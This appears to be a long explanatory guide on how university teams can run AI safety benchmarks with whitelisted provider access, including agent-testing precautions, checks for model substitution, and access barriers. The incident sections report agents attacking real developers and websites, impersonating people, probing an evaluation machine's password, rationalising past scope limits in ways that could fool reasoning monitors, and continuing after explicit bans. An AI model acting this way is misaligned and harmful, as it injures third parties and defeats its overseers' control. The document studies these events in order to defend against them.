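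Some of the causes were UK AISI's own mistakes. The task was hard, and in some runs the instructions wrongly put the intended solution off limits, leaving the agent no permitted way to succeed. In seven of the ten Mythos 5 runs with faulty instructions, the model tried to attack the forbidden route anyway, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The agent also went beyond its task in some runs with correct instructions, so the faulty ones don't fully explain its behavior. UK AISI hadn't told the agents to stay away from real people, because it hadn't been clear that earlier models needed this instruction.

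The accounts differ slightly on how the agents treated the test environment. UK AISI said no agent tried to break out of the sandbox (the sealed-off environment where the agent works) or attack UK AISI's own systems. But XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic reviewed eight further runs and found that in six of them Mythos 5 repeatedly guessed at the evaluation computer's password. Both accounts could be right if that computer counted as part of the sandbox, but evaluators should still expect agents to probe the security of the test environment.

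### Replaying the incident

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested for UK AISI whether Mythos 5 would have stopped if it had known more. They went back to the point just before the model submitted the malicious code and added facts to its summary of its earlier work. These facts indicated that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, and that the model was on the real internet. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns in a simulation with no internet connection.

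When asked separately after about four additions, Mythos 5 said more than half the time that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. It still attacked in every sample after 16 additions. When the researchers then added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

The explicit ban helped, and it might have worked better in the main instructions, where evaluators usually set the scope. But a 12% failure rate is far too high when the target is a real person. An evaluator should state the limits plainly and build the environment as if the agent will ignore them.

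The replays also suggest that a monitor should raise a simple alarm on any connection to an unapproved address, because such an alarm doesn't depend on what the model believes. Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for concluding that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it found a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant and inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent, although human developers use such assistants too. All the clearly invalid reasons that the researchers found supported continuing the attack. A monitor that reads the model's reasoning might accept such an excuse, and Anthropic found that one of its own monitors would probably have missed a similar incident for that reason.

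Järviniemi and colleagues also put eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges in which earlier attempts had failed. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of samples and GPT-6 Astra in 32%. Four other models did so in 0.3% to 8% of samples, and Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never did. The researchers built these scenarios to recreate the pressures of the July test, so the rates don't estimate how often models would do this in an ordinary agent benchmark.

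Anthropic's newer models did much better than Mythos 5, but relaxing the precautions for them would be risky. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic thinks better training may have contributed. Järviniemi and colleagues found that the newer models were also much more likely to suspect a test of their alignment, and couldn't tell which explained the improvement. When Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 held back, they mostly cited practical obstacles rather than harm. This is worrying, but it suggests that practical obstacles work.

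### Accidental connections and unwilling targets

UK AISI enabled internet access deliberately, but it can also be left on by accident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, all during evaluations from the same outside partner. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the models connected. The instructions may have made things worse, because a model that believes them has a reason to treat every system it finds as part of the exercise.

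Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes an evaluation in which the company's engineers invented a name for the target business that happened to match a real but little-known domain. Most runs stayed inside the simulation, but in a handful, the models tried to get into the real domain, which they could reach because internet access was on.

*AI agents attempted exploits on our website*, by the research group Epoch AI, describes such testing from the perspective of a website it affected. It covers three events in October 2026 involving Trajectory Labs, a public benefit corporation, during a third-party alignment evaluation. Agents probed Epoch AI's site and impersonated staff, but accessed no private data.

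An evaluator and a provider can agree on how to use a model, but neither can authorise an attack on somebody else's website. The site's owner may not even know that an evaluation is under way, and impersonation makes it harder for the owner to work out whom to contact. The evaluator knows which agents it was running, so it should be the first to make contact.

Ordinary agent benchmarks carry a milder form of the risk, even without whitelisting. A volunteer's post of 14 October in Transluce's *Incident Investigations* describes agents that tried to get past registration and bot checks during public benchmark runs. The agents ran on models from the MiniMax, GLM and Grok families. The post doesn't establish that any of them succeeded.

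### Building the environment for agents

UK AISI (2026) concluded that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. The university team can mostly meet this requirement by giving the agent no internet access. The program that sends requests to the provider can run on one machine while the agent's commands run on another, and only the first machine needs a connection. The team can supply tools from a local copy. If a task needs an outside site, the team can allow that one address and block the rest.

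Offline tests are less realistic because a real attacker can look things up and download software, so they may understate what a model can do. This is a problem for an institute that wants to find a model's maximum ability. UK AISI now requires staff to justify internet access instead of granting it by default, and it hopes to preserve realism with finer network controls. Staying offline is less of a problem for a university benchmark that compares several models under the same conditions.

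The team should check the isolation before each batch. It can try to reach an outside address from the agent's machine, and cancel the batch if it gets a response. It can give simulated targets web addresses that end in ".test", which nobody can register on the public internet. A person should also solve each task by the intended route to confirm that it can be solved that way.

Each run should start on a clean machine, but that keeps the runs separate only if the agents can't interact elsewhere. In UK AISI's test, one agent posted public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate with others, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind.

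*Securing AI testing environments* (2026), guidance from the Australian government, covers tests with reduced or disabled safeguards. It recommends working out beforehand how an agent could misuse its tools, limiting the agent's permissions, using short-lived credentials and testing the emergency shutdown. For the university team, the shutdown should cut the agent's network connection first, then halt the machines and save the logs. Revoking the provider's key isn't enough, because a script the agent has already started may keep running.

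An incident can also cause long delays for an evaluator. UK AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it resumed most of its evaluation work only around the start of October, after tightening its internet controls, adding live monitoring and reassessing its test designs. A pause of about two months could easily outlast a university team's access to a particular model version.

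### Adding incidents to the agreement

A direct agreement that covers agents should list the network addresses the agent's machine can reach and require both sides to approve any additions. It should also set a short deadline, perhaps a few hours, for telling the provider about any action against an outsider, and name the people who can order a test stopped.

The evaluator should be free to warn affected people without waiting for the provider to approve the wording. UK AISI notified GitHub before publishing its report, and the two worked together to remove what the agent had left behind and alert the users the agent had contacted. The agreement's exception for urgent safety warnings should therefore cover incidents too.

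Both sides will then want to read the transcripts. UK AISI and Anthropic agreed that a few researchers at each organisation could analyse the full transcripts, while a larger group saw redacted versions. Järviniemi and colleagues say UK AISI is also sharing the transcripts with METR for an independent review. A university could do the same, so that outsiders can check the provider's account of its own model.

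Old logs can reveal incidents months after they happen. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It didn't find the fourth, which happened in January, until August, when it was gathering transcripts for METR. UK AISI searched about 40,000 past transcripts for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. The university team couldn't run searches like these if it deleted its logs as soon as it had its scores. It may want to delete the 4,800 unsafe replies early, but keeping the agents' logs encrypted for a year seems a reasonable compromise.

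Responsibility for damage is harder to settle, and The Record notes that the recent incidents have raised questions about liability. A cap on what the university owes the provider doesn't bind the owner of a damaged website, who could still make a claim against the university or the provider. A fair division would probably make each party responsible for what it controls. The evaluator would answer for the network and the instructions, an outside builder for faults in the environment it supplied, and the provider for supplying a different model or setting from the one agreed.

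Before signing the agreement, the university should ask its insurer whether its policy covers an AI agent's attack on a third party. If it doesn't, the team can drop the hacking tasks and still run its 1,000 prompts, which need few of these precautions.

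## Checking and reporting which system was tested

A provider that can recognise the university team's requests can also handle them differently from customers' requests. The team sees only the replies, so before it publishes a rate of unsafe replies, it has to check whether that rate describes the system the public uses.

Some differences between the tested system and the public one are deliberate and disclosed, as when an agreement turns off the classifiers and the team knows that ordinary customers get something else. Providers' own tests can differ in the same way. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports some tests with Fable's safeguards on and others without them, and identifies the system used for each result. For expert red-teaming and some automated biology tests, Anthropic used an earlier, helpful-only version. It didn't directly compare that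 version with the final Mythos 5, but expected their dangerous abilities to be broadly similar.

The tested system can also differ from the public one by accident. In 2025, infrastructure bugs at Anthropic degraded Claude's replies for weeks before the company detected them. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reports that the bugs affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak. A similar mistake could leave a whitelisted account on an older model after everyone else has moved to a new one.

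A provider could also deliberately give testers a better system than other users get. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes how a dishonest provider might compare incoming prompts with known benchmarks, answer any match with the advertised model, and use a cheaper model for all other prompts. The paper presents this as a possible attack and doesn't report that any company has done it.

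A gap between two scores doesn't show what caused it. A team that finds one should publish it, ask the provider to explain it, and allege manipulation only with evidence of intent.

### Pin the version and log every reply

The team should start by requesting a snapshot, which is one fixed version of a model. The alternative, an alias, is a general name that the provider can point at newer versions. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's alias "deepseek-chat" stayed the same for 19 months while the model behind it went through ten documented releases.

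All nine providers whose public documentation was checked offered dated or otherwise versioned names, but only five documented a name that customers could pin to a snapshot, and only two published a list showing where each alias currently points. The form of a name doesn't reliably show whether it refers to a fixed snapshot. Anthropic's model names have had no date since Claude 4.6, yet they still refer to fixed snapshots.

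Even when a team requests a pinned model version, the provider can still change a classifier or system prompt, and the same model can behave differently on another company's servers. Microsoft's Azure, for example, applies a content filter by default that OpenAI's own API doesn't have. The team should therefore record both the version it requested and the company that hosted each model.

Next, the team's script should log the time, the account, the model requested, the model named in the response and the reason the reply ended for each reply. This will catch any fallback that the provider reports and any mistakes in the team's own settings, but not a substitution that the provider hides or doesn't know about, because the provider fills in the model's name.

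### Send matched prompts through both routes

The third check is to send the same prompts through the whitelisted route and the public route, with the same settings, on the same days and in random order. The agreement should also cover the public account, or the provider may suspend that account for running the check. It would be even better for a partner university to run the public half from an ordinary account and name that account only afterwards, so that the provider couldn't give both accounts special treatment.

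Suppose the smaller company among the team's four providers agrees to stop its classifiers from blocking prompts on the whitelisted route. As in the earlier example, its public route blocks 300 prompts and gives 70 unsafe replies to the other 700. The team should compare the routes only on the 700 prompts that both answered, because the whitelisted total also includes replies to the 300 that the public route blocked. If the model is the same, the whitelisted route should also give about 70 unsafe replies to those 700. If it gives 105, the rate has risen from 10% to 15%, and the team needs to know whether chance could explain the increase.

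(This works if the filter stops prompts. If it stops replies partway, the public replies that get through will be safer than average even if the model is identical. The team would then need the classifier's verdicts, so that it could drop the whitelisted replies that the filter would have stopped.)

The usual formula for the number of prompts needed on each route is:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

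Here p₁ and p₂ are the two unsafe rates that the team wants to tell apart. The value of z₁ is 1.96 for a 5% risk of a false alarm, and z₂ is 0.84 for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. For 10% and 15%, the calculation is:

n = 7.85 × (0.09 + 0.1275) ÷ 0.0025 ≈ 683

The team needs about 680 prompts per route, so its 700 are just enough. Smaller gaps require many more prompts. The team could tell 10% from 20% with about 200 prompts per route, but would need about 3,800 to tell 10% from 12%. It can't reach 3,800 by counting its five replies to each prompt separately, because five replies to one prompt usually carry less information than single replies to five different prompts.

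Checking several models also raises the number of prompts needed. If the team ran this comparison on all six models with a 5% risk of a false alarm each time, it would have about a 26% chance of at least one false alarm. Dividing the 5% among the six comparisons keeps the overall risk to no more than 5%, but the team would then need about 1,050 prompts per route.

Using the same prompts on both routes can reduce the number of prompts needed. The formula assumes that each route gets a separate set, so some of the difference between routes could come from one set being harder. Matched prompts remove that source of noise. Requests that the model always refuses or always answers add nothing to the difference, so only the prompts on which the two routes disagree affect the result.

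For matched prompts, the team replaces the part of the formula in square brackets with d − (p₁ − p₂)², where d is the share of prompts on which the routes disagree. Suppose 7% of prompts get an unsafe reply only on the whitelisted route and 2% only on the public route. The gap is still five points and d is 9%, so the team needs about 275 prompts. If two replies to the same prompt were no more alike than replies to different prompts, d would be 22% and the team would again need about 680 prompts.

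Some disagreement is ordinary randomness, which the team can measure by running the public route twice and comparing the results.

Finding no significant difference doesn't prove that the systems are the same. A test with 80% power to detect a five-point gap will miss a real gap of that size one time in five. The team should therefore publish the range of differences consistent with its data. With 700 prompts per route and 10% of responses unsafe on each, that range is about three points either way, or narrower if matching helps.

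### Model Equality Testing

Two different models can both give unsafe replies 10% of the time, so the team may want to compare the text as well. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a way to do this from replies alone. The tester collects one sample of replies from a reference and another from the API in question, using the same prompts and settings. For each pair of replies to the same prompt, the tester counts the positions at which both have the same token. The test statistic, called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), is:

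MMD = average match within the reference sample + average match within the API sample − 2 × average match between the two samples

If replies match at 12 positions on average within each sample but at only 9 between the samples, the statistic is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6. If one model wrote all the replies, the statistic should be close to zero. To find out whether 6 is unusually large, the tester can shuffle the replies between the two samples many times and recalculate the statistic each time. If the real value is higher than 95% of the shuffled ones, the tester concludes that the samples came from different systems.

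In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of ten replies to each, the test had a median power of 77.4% to detect quantisation (storing the model's numbers less precisely to save money) and watermarking (hiding a signal in the text). It could also tell almost any two models apart, although its power fell to about 75% for some pairs within Meta's Llama family.

Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints, each a single model served by one company, in the summer of 2024. Nine companies were serving four Llama models, and Meta's published weights provided a known reference for each model. The test flagged 11 of the 31 endpoints. Perplexity failed every test, while Azure, Deepinfra and Together AI passed every one. Some flagged endpoints were further from Meta's weights than a different model would have been. Each audit cost less than $1.

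A flag shows that the output differs but doesn't identify the cause, which can be quantisation, a faulty setting or a substituted model. Liang co-founded Together AI, though the researchers state they didn't share the work with any of the companies before publication.

The university team doesn't have the weights of its six closed models, but it can test the whitelisted route using the public route as the reference. Sending 25 harmless prompts ten times through each route takes 500 requests per model. Harmless prompts should rarely set off a classifier, so switching the filters off shouldn't affect the result. The test would probably reveal a whitelisted account that gets a different model for everything, but it would miss a provider that switches models only for prompts that look harmful.

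### When only some replies come from another model

Mixing is much harder to detect than a complete swap. When Cai and colleagues took 20% of the replies from a quantised copy of a large Llama model and the rest from the original, the MMD test did no better than chance. Text classifiers also did no better than guessing, distinguishing quantised models from the originals with about 50% accuracy. Asking a model for its name is unreliable too, because the provider can instruct it to give a different one.

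Honest providers also make checking harder by choosing different settings, such as how random the replies are. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) proposes an alternative to the MMD test and compares the two on three public APIs. In October 2026, the company TokenRhythm Technologies published *API-TAIL* (2026), which adjusts for differences in settings and then counts the replies that the advertised model would have been very unlikely to write. With 200 requests, it detected a 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 set-ups, and it wrongly flagged honest endpoints at most 6.9% of the time. After the researchers adapted the two older tests to allow for the same variety of honest settings, neither detected any 10% substitution in the main comparison.

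*API-TAIL* never detected a 10% substitution in one set-up, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, served from the developer's own platform. It also needs the advertised model's weights, so the university team can't use it on closed models, where a small share of substituted replies may go unnoticed. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), a study of unofficial resellers, warns that passing the MMD test doesn't certify that a company is serving the right model.

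A provider that recognises the test can defeat most of these methods. *AgentProv* (2026), which identifies models by how they use tools, trained a small model to imitate a larger one on 48 types of test question. The imitation passed on those types but failed on 12 that it hadn't seen, so the benchmark team has good reason to keep some prompts private and write new ones for each round. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) presents a cryptographic method that hides from the provider which questions the auditor picked from a larger pool. The provider can then be confident of passing only if its model does well across the whole pool.

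Cai and colleagues see more promise in trusted hardware, a sealed part of a processor that can prove which code and weights it is running. In their test with a small Llama model and 64 simultaneous requests, it reduced text output per second by less than 3%. But the provider has to install the hardware and let outsiders check the proof, so a benchmark team can only ask the provider to do this.

### Repeat the checks after updates

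A comparison made in January is weak evidence about the model in June. The team should repeat it after every announced update and run a smaller test between updates to catch unannounced changes.

Testers can use log-probabilities to monitor endpoints very cheaply. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the single letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and asked for one token back, at a cost of about 14 cents a year per endpoint. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them on models with public weights and none on the 19 OpenAI endpoints.

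The method can't show what changed. When the researchers asked four companies about earlier suspected changes, two didn't reply and two wouldn't give details, though one of those said it makes changes regularly. The method also works only if the API returns log-probabilities. The researchers found that 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter returned them. Anthropic's API didn't when Cai and colleagues checked in March 2025.

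The 2026 method from Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues needs only the model's text output. It uses prompts on which the model's two likeliest first tokens are almost tied, so even a tiny change to the model is enough to change which one it outputs. To find these prompts, the tester sends each of many random prompts three times at the lowest randomness setting and keeps those that produce more than one answer. This took fewer than 1,500 requests for most of the APIs they tested. They tried the method on 131 endpoints, and it cost about a thirtieth as much as the next cheapest text-only method.

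The university team could run one of these checks at the start, middle and end of its benchmark. If a check shows a change, the team should send the matched prompts again and report results from before and after the change separately.

### Versions that differed or couldn't be traced

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard on which people compare replies from two anonymous models and vote on them. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the Arena let some companies test many private versions and publish only the score they preferred. Meta tested 27 versions shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google tested ten between January and March 2025. The Arena also did not guarantee that the version on the leaderboard matched the one in the public API.

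To find out how much this could help, the researchers entered two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so the gap was probably luck, but four other models ranked between the copies. A company that can discard the lower score therefore gets a better rank by luck. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097. The paper also simulates the advantage, but its figures are inconsistent (about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another), so the real entries are better evidence.

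Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticise and entered four private versions of its own for the study. The researchers accept that private testing has legitimate uses, and the Arena allowed it, so the numbers alone don't show that Meta or Google cheated. A benchmark team can avoid the problem by agreeing in advance to publish every score, or at least the number of versions it tested.

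The complaints of June 2026 concerned Claude Fable 5, a model that was already public, and the hidden safeguard that weakened some of its help with frontier AI development, such as designing training systems or AI chips. Anthropic disclosed the safeguard in the system card when the model came out on 9 June. Willison (2026), a software developer, quoted the original wording on his blog before Anthropic replaced it. The safeguard's methods included changing the prompt, steering the model's internal activity and making small adjustments to its weights. Anthropic estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

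Researchers objected within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, calling the policy "appalling" and "anti-science". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called it "secret sabotage".

In a statement that Willison (2026) quoted the next day, Anthropic explained that a visible safeguard takes longer to make robust because people can probe it for weaknesses. It said an invisible one could be narrower and ready sooner, with very few false alarms. Anthropic called choosing the invisible safeguard "the wrong tradeoff", apologised and announced the switch to a visible fallback within two days of the release.

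Anthropic had disclosed the policy but didn't mark the affected replies, which evaluators need to be able to identify. Pinning the version wouldn't have helped, and the log would have shown the right model's name. Comparing access routes would have revealed the safeguard only if whitelisting had switched it off. The safeguard affected 0.03% of traffic, so a team sending 1,000 ordinary requests would probably never have triggered it, but a benchmark of AI research skills might have triggered it constantly.

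Outsiders usually can't trace a published safety result to the model customers use. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, for example, refers to "gpt-5-thinking", while the API offers dated snapshots, and the card doesn't specify which snapshot OpenAI tested. Abraham and Bucknall found that seven of the nine providers published numerical safety results. Only Anthropic named the tested snapshot in a form customers could request, and Abraham and Bucknall gave it only partial credit because some of its figures were the highest across several internal versions. None of the nine gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering a request was the one in the safety report.

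This seems to be at least partly a choice. The hosting company Replicate labels each version with a hash, an identifier calculated from its contents. An evaluator who records the hash can later confirm that the files are identical. Providers of closed models could in principle publish something similar without releasing their weights.

Abraham and Bucknall also found that only three of the nine providers' terms allowed outside benchmarking. They scored this strictly. Cohere's terms ban benchmarking explicitly, but OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI lost the point because their restrictions on competing products could plausibly cover it. A university that isn't building a rival model can reasonably argue that those clauses don't apply to it. Competitors do face a risk, since Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's API access under such a clause in July 2025, and benchmarking was reportedly among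 its concerns. The count may already be out of date, because OpenAI's usage policies of November 2026 permit benchmarking within limits. One person did all the scoring, and a co-author then checked the evidence.

### A reporting template

Since readers can't trace the model, the team should publish what it knows about the test conditions next to its scores. The table below is a filled-in example for the six models, with invented figures. The team sends each of its 1,000 prompts five times, for 5,000 requests per model on each route. OpenRouter has approved the public runs, and the smaller company has also signed a direct agreement. The route comparison uses the first reply to each prompt.

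| Field | OpenAI (two models), Anthropic (two) and Google (one) | Smaller company's model, public route | Smaller company's model, whitelisted route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route | Public models through OpenRouter | Public model through OpenRouter | Company's own API, from a whitelisted account |
| Enrolment | OpenRouter's red-teaming approval; no trusted-access programme | OpenRouter's red-teaming approval | Direct agreement, with its terms in an appendix |
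| Version | Five pinned snapshots, with exact names in an appendix | Pinned snapshot | Same snapshot name; the company confirms that the model is the same |
| Safeguard state | Ordinary filters on | Ordinary filters on | Classifiers run but don't block; ordinary model, not helpful-only |
| Blocked requests, out of 5,000 per model | OpenAI 900 and 600; Anthropic 1,100 and 450; Google 200 | 1,500 | None; the classifiers flagged 1,500 |
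| Fallback share | 0%; fallback off where the team could control it, and no other model named in any response | 0%, according to the model named in each response | 0%, according to the model named in each response |
| Dates | 11–22 January 2027 | 11–22 January 2027 | 11–22 January 2027 |
| Route comparison | None; the team used only one route | 70 unsafe replies to the 700 prompts that both routes answered | 74 unsafe replies to the same 700; difference 0.6 points (95% interval −1.3 to 2.4) |
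| Funding | University grant | University grant | Free requests from the company, whatever the results |
| Provider review | None | Company read the draft for 30 days, with no veto | Company read the draft for 30 days, with no veto |
| Redactions | None by providers; the team withheld dangerous replies | None by the company; the team withheld dangerous replies | One detail of the filter's design, at the company's request; no score depends on it |

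## Why academic benchmarks rarely keep such arrangements

Most academic benchmarks probably have no whitelisted access to report in that template. Nobody appears to have surveyed how many had a provider's permission, so the best available check is how researchers describe their access in individual papers.

### Six benchmarks and how they reached the models

*AIR-BENCH 2024* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested 22 models on 5,694 risky prompts, covering 314 categories of risk taken from government regulations and company policies. *SkillSafetyBench* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) has 155 test cases in which a coding agent gets a harmless task but the files it relies on contain malicious material. The other four are *TukaBench* (2026), which tests jailbreaks in African languages; *Code as a Weapon* (2026), a bank of requests for malicious code; *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), which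 classifies the ways models refuse; and the biology benchmark by Zhu and colleagues.

None of the six teams mentions a provider's permission when describing how they reached the models or handled blocked requests. Zeng and colleagues used the companies' own platforms and APIs. The TukaBench team used official APIs and OpenRouter, which now requires prior approval for red-teaming. Jin and colleagues come closest to discussing permission in the notes on their public release, which make users responsible for following the model providers' terms. Every team that reuses the benchmark therefore has to work out whether those terms allow the tests.

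Six papers can't show what share of benchmarks have permission. Some of these teams may have had an arrangement and not mentioned it, and others may have asked for one without success. Academic arrangements do exist. Two Spanish universities tested o3-mini at OpenAI's invitation, but that arrangement covered only one pre-release version.

The teams also treated blocks in incompatible ways. When Google's filter returned an error for a Gemini request, Zeng and colleagues scored it 1, the same as a refusal. The sample instructions for their automated grader assign only 0.5 to an ordinary empty reply. Gemini 1.5 Pro ranked just behind the Claude 3 models for refusing risky requests, and the filter may have raised its rank.

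Jin and colleagues recorded "attack not observed" when a provider's safety system stopped a run. They saw such stops only with GPT-5.5 running in OpenAI's Codex program, and only on attacks that tamper with the software environment. Those attacks succeeded in 8 of 26 cases with the older GPT-5.4 and 3 of 26 with GPT-5.5. Some of that improvement could have come from the safety system rather than the model.

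*You Shouldn't Have Asked* does not count 58 blocks as refusals but still divides by all 200 replies collected from each model, so each block slightly lowers a model's refusal rate. The same filter would raise a model's refusal rate in AIR-BENCH.

### Slow programmes and short projects

*External researcher access to closed foundation models* (Harrington and Vermeulen, 2024), written with support from the Mozilla Foundation, is the fullest account of why researchers struggle to get access. It examines the arrangements at OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Cohere, Midjourney and Inflection, and draws on interviews with researchers, mostly from March and April 2024. The report is now more than two years old and some details have changed, but several of the obstacles remain.

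One reason is that each company runs its own process, so a team that wants to compare six providers has to persuade six sets of staff. It also has to reapply periodically, because none of the access programmes that Adan and colleagues examined renews automatically.

New models add to the work. xAI withdrew Grok-3 and Grok-4 while the TukaBench team was still working, so the team could report only the results it already had. An agreement that named those two models would have become useless before the project ended. Old results may also not hold for newer versions. Zeng and colleagues tested four versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo on the risks listed in OpenAI's policies and found that the average refusal rate fell from above 60% in the older versions to below 40% in the newest. A team that wants to catch such changes needs permission to test each new version.

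The timetable doesn't suit academic publishing either. In 2024, Harrington and Vermeulen found that applications for research credits took about four weeks at Anthropic and four to six at OpenAI. OpenAI now reviews applications quarterly, so a team that just misses a review could wait more than four months for its credits. Conference deadlines are fixed, and the team can start the same day on an ordinary account.

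University contract offices can take even longer when an agreement includes confidentiality terms. Harrington and Vermeulen found that companies expected strict confidentiality from outside testers of unreleased models because they feared leaks about what the models could do. A doctoral student may need to include the test results in a thesis, so the university has good reason to read such terms carefully. Lavinda waited 18 days for a much simpler approval.

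Projects also lose the people who know how the arrangement works. The student who negotiated it may graduate, and a successor may not know whom to call when the provider suspends the account. Little published evidence exists on how often this ends an arrangement. But Harrington and Vermeulen asked companies to support longer-term work such as monitoring as well as one-off projects, which suggests that the programmes of the time didn't serve longer-term work well.

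### Whom the companies choose

Harrington and Vermeulen mainly criticised companies for acting as gatekeepers, which lets them favour research that matches their own priorities or threatens their business less. Inflection brought in outside testers for bioengineering because it considered that field high-risk. OpenAI acknowledged that its testers for GPT-4 leaned towards English-speaking academics in the US, Canada and the UK, and later recruited more widely. Anthropic gave API credits to a US government programme for researchers, but not for research on model safety.

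None of this shows that a company turned down a benchmark because it expected a bad score. A company with limited staff has to choose which teams to work with, and biological weapons are a sensible priority. But whatever the reason, a team that studies fraud or self-harm may never get access. Government backing didn't guarantee access at the time either. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all released new models without giving UK AISI early access.

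A university team also has little to offer in return. According to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), outside evaluations typically happen when a company opts in or commissions and pays for them. A company that pays for a test gets advice on its own model, often before release. A public benchmark offers the company much less, and the team can include its model anyway by using an ordinary account.

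AI companies have given outsiders this kind of access when an event gave them a reason to. In 2023, Anthropic, Google, Cohere and OpenAI supplied models for a large public red-teaming event at the hacker conference DEF CON. Harrington and Vermeulen report that the test APIs had high rate limits and no bans for inappropriate prompts. The organisers provided secure laptops and a process for reporting flaws. Since four competitors could whitelist the same outsiders at once, the obstacle for academic benchmarks is probably not technical. The organisers made one arrangement for a whole crowd of testers, whereas a benchmark team has to ask each company for ongoing access for a handful of people.

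### When there is no programme to apply to

Gorijavolu and colleagues ran into a more basic problem when they tried to study whether health chatbots treat patients differently or tell them what they want to hear. They created simulated patients who differed in location, browsing context, beliefs and social circumstances, and turned questionnaires, including one on attitudes to vaccination, into conversations. Their paper describes five barriers and reports no findings about the chatbots.

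- Single factual questions produced stable answers, which hid flattery that emerged over a longer conversation.
- The browser services didn't disclose which facts about a user affect the answers, and the researchers couldn't always reset them to a clean state.
- Terms of service, rate limits and bot detection restricted large-scale testing.
- Accuracy scores missed tone and omissions, and a model used as a grader might share the chatbots' bias.
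- The models changed without version names that would let others repeat the work.

Permission from the companies would mainly help with the restrictions on large-scale testing. The researchers would still have to decide when reassurance becomes flattery, and would need the companies to disclose much more about how their services work.

Gorijavolu and colleagues compare their position with that of security researchers before safe harbours were common, and conclude that "no reliable permission pathway exists". They don't describe applying to any company, so this is their judgement of the options rather than a record of refusals. It seems fair, because the main research programmes at OpenAI and Anthropic provide API credits, which don't help with tests in a browser.

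### An illustrative estimate of the staff time

There seem to be no published figures for the time a university spends on these arrangements. The estimate below uses invented but plausible numbers for a team that has direct agreements with six providers. It assumes that each provider releases three models a year that the team wants to test, and that the team publishes one paper a year.

| Task, per provider | Hours in the first year | Hours in each later year |
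|---|---|---|
| Negotiating the agreement (40 hours for researchers, 20 for the contract office) | 60 | 0 |
| Renewing it (15 hours for researchers, 5 for the contract office) | 0 | 20 |
| Adding new models and checking their settings (three models, 6 hours each) | 18 | 18 |
| Routine contact, including blocked accounts (1 hour a month) | 12 | 12 |
| Handling the provider's comments on the paper | 8 | 8 |
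| Total for one provider | 98 | 58 |
| Total for six providers | 588 | 348 |

If a full-time employee works 1,600 hours a year, the agreements take up about 37% of a post in the first year and 22% in each later year. This estimate leaves out work on the benchmark itself, the weeks spent waiting for replies and any serious incident. If the person in charge leaves and a successor needs 10 hours per provider to take over, that adds 60 hours for six providers.

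Negotiations account for 360 of the 588 hours in the first year. A standard contract that halved that time would reduce the total to 408 hours, or about a quarter of a post. If every task took twice as long as assumed, the first year would need almost three-quarters of a post. In either case, the work is hard to fit around a doctoral student's research, and few grants for a single benchmark would cover it. A consortium can spread the same hours over several benchmarks.

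### Reasons to turn an arrangement down

Some teams that could get an arrangement would still have good reason to refuse it. Suppose the university team reports that a model gives unsafe replies to 16% of the team's prompts when the filters are off. Other researchers can't repeat the test to check that figure unless they can also use the model without its filters.

Results from ordinary accounts aren't easy to reproduce either. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) argues that closed models are generally unsuitable for research that evaluates or compares models, because providers disclose too little about them. TukaBench's Grok results, for example, are hard to reproduce because xAI has withdrawn both models. A private route makes this worse because only people the provider has chosen can repeat the test, even while the model is available. The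 team could ask the provider to briefly give a second university the same access. Publishing the replies would let others check the grading, but it wouldn't show that the model would produce those replies again.

Another objection to whitelisted access is that ordinary users don't have it. Harrington and Vermeulen advise researchers who study the safety of a deployed model to use its ordinary commercial API or public interface, because a company might supply a slightly different model through a special research API. This is good advice for testing the deployed product, but not for studying the model behind the filters. It is sensible to keep the public run and add a whitelisted one, with matched prompts to check whether the models differ.

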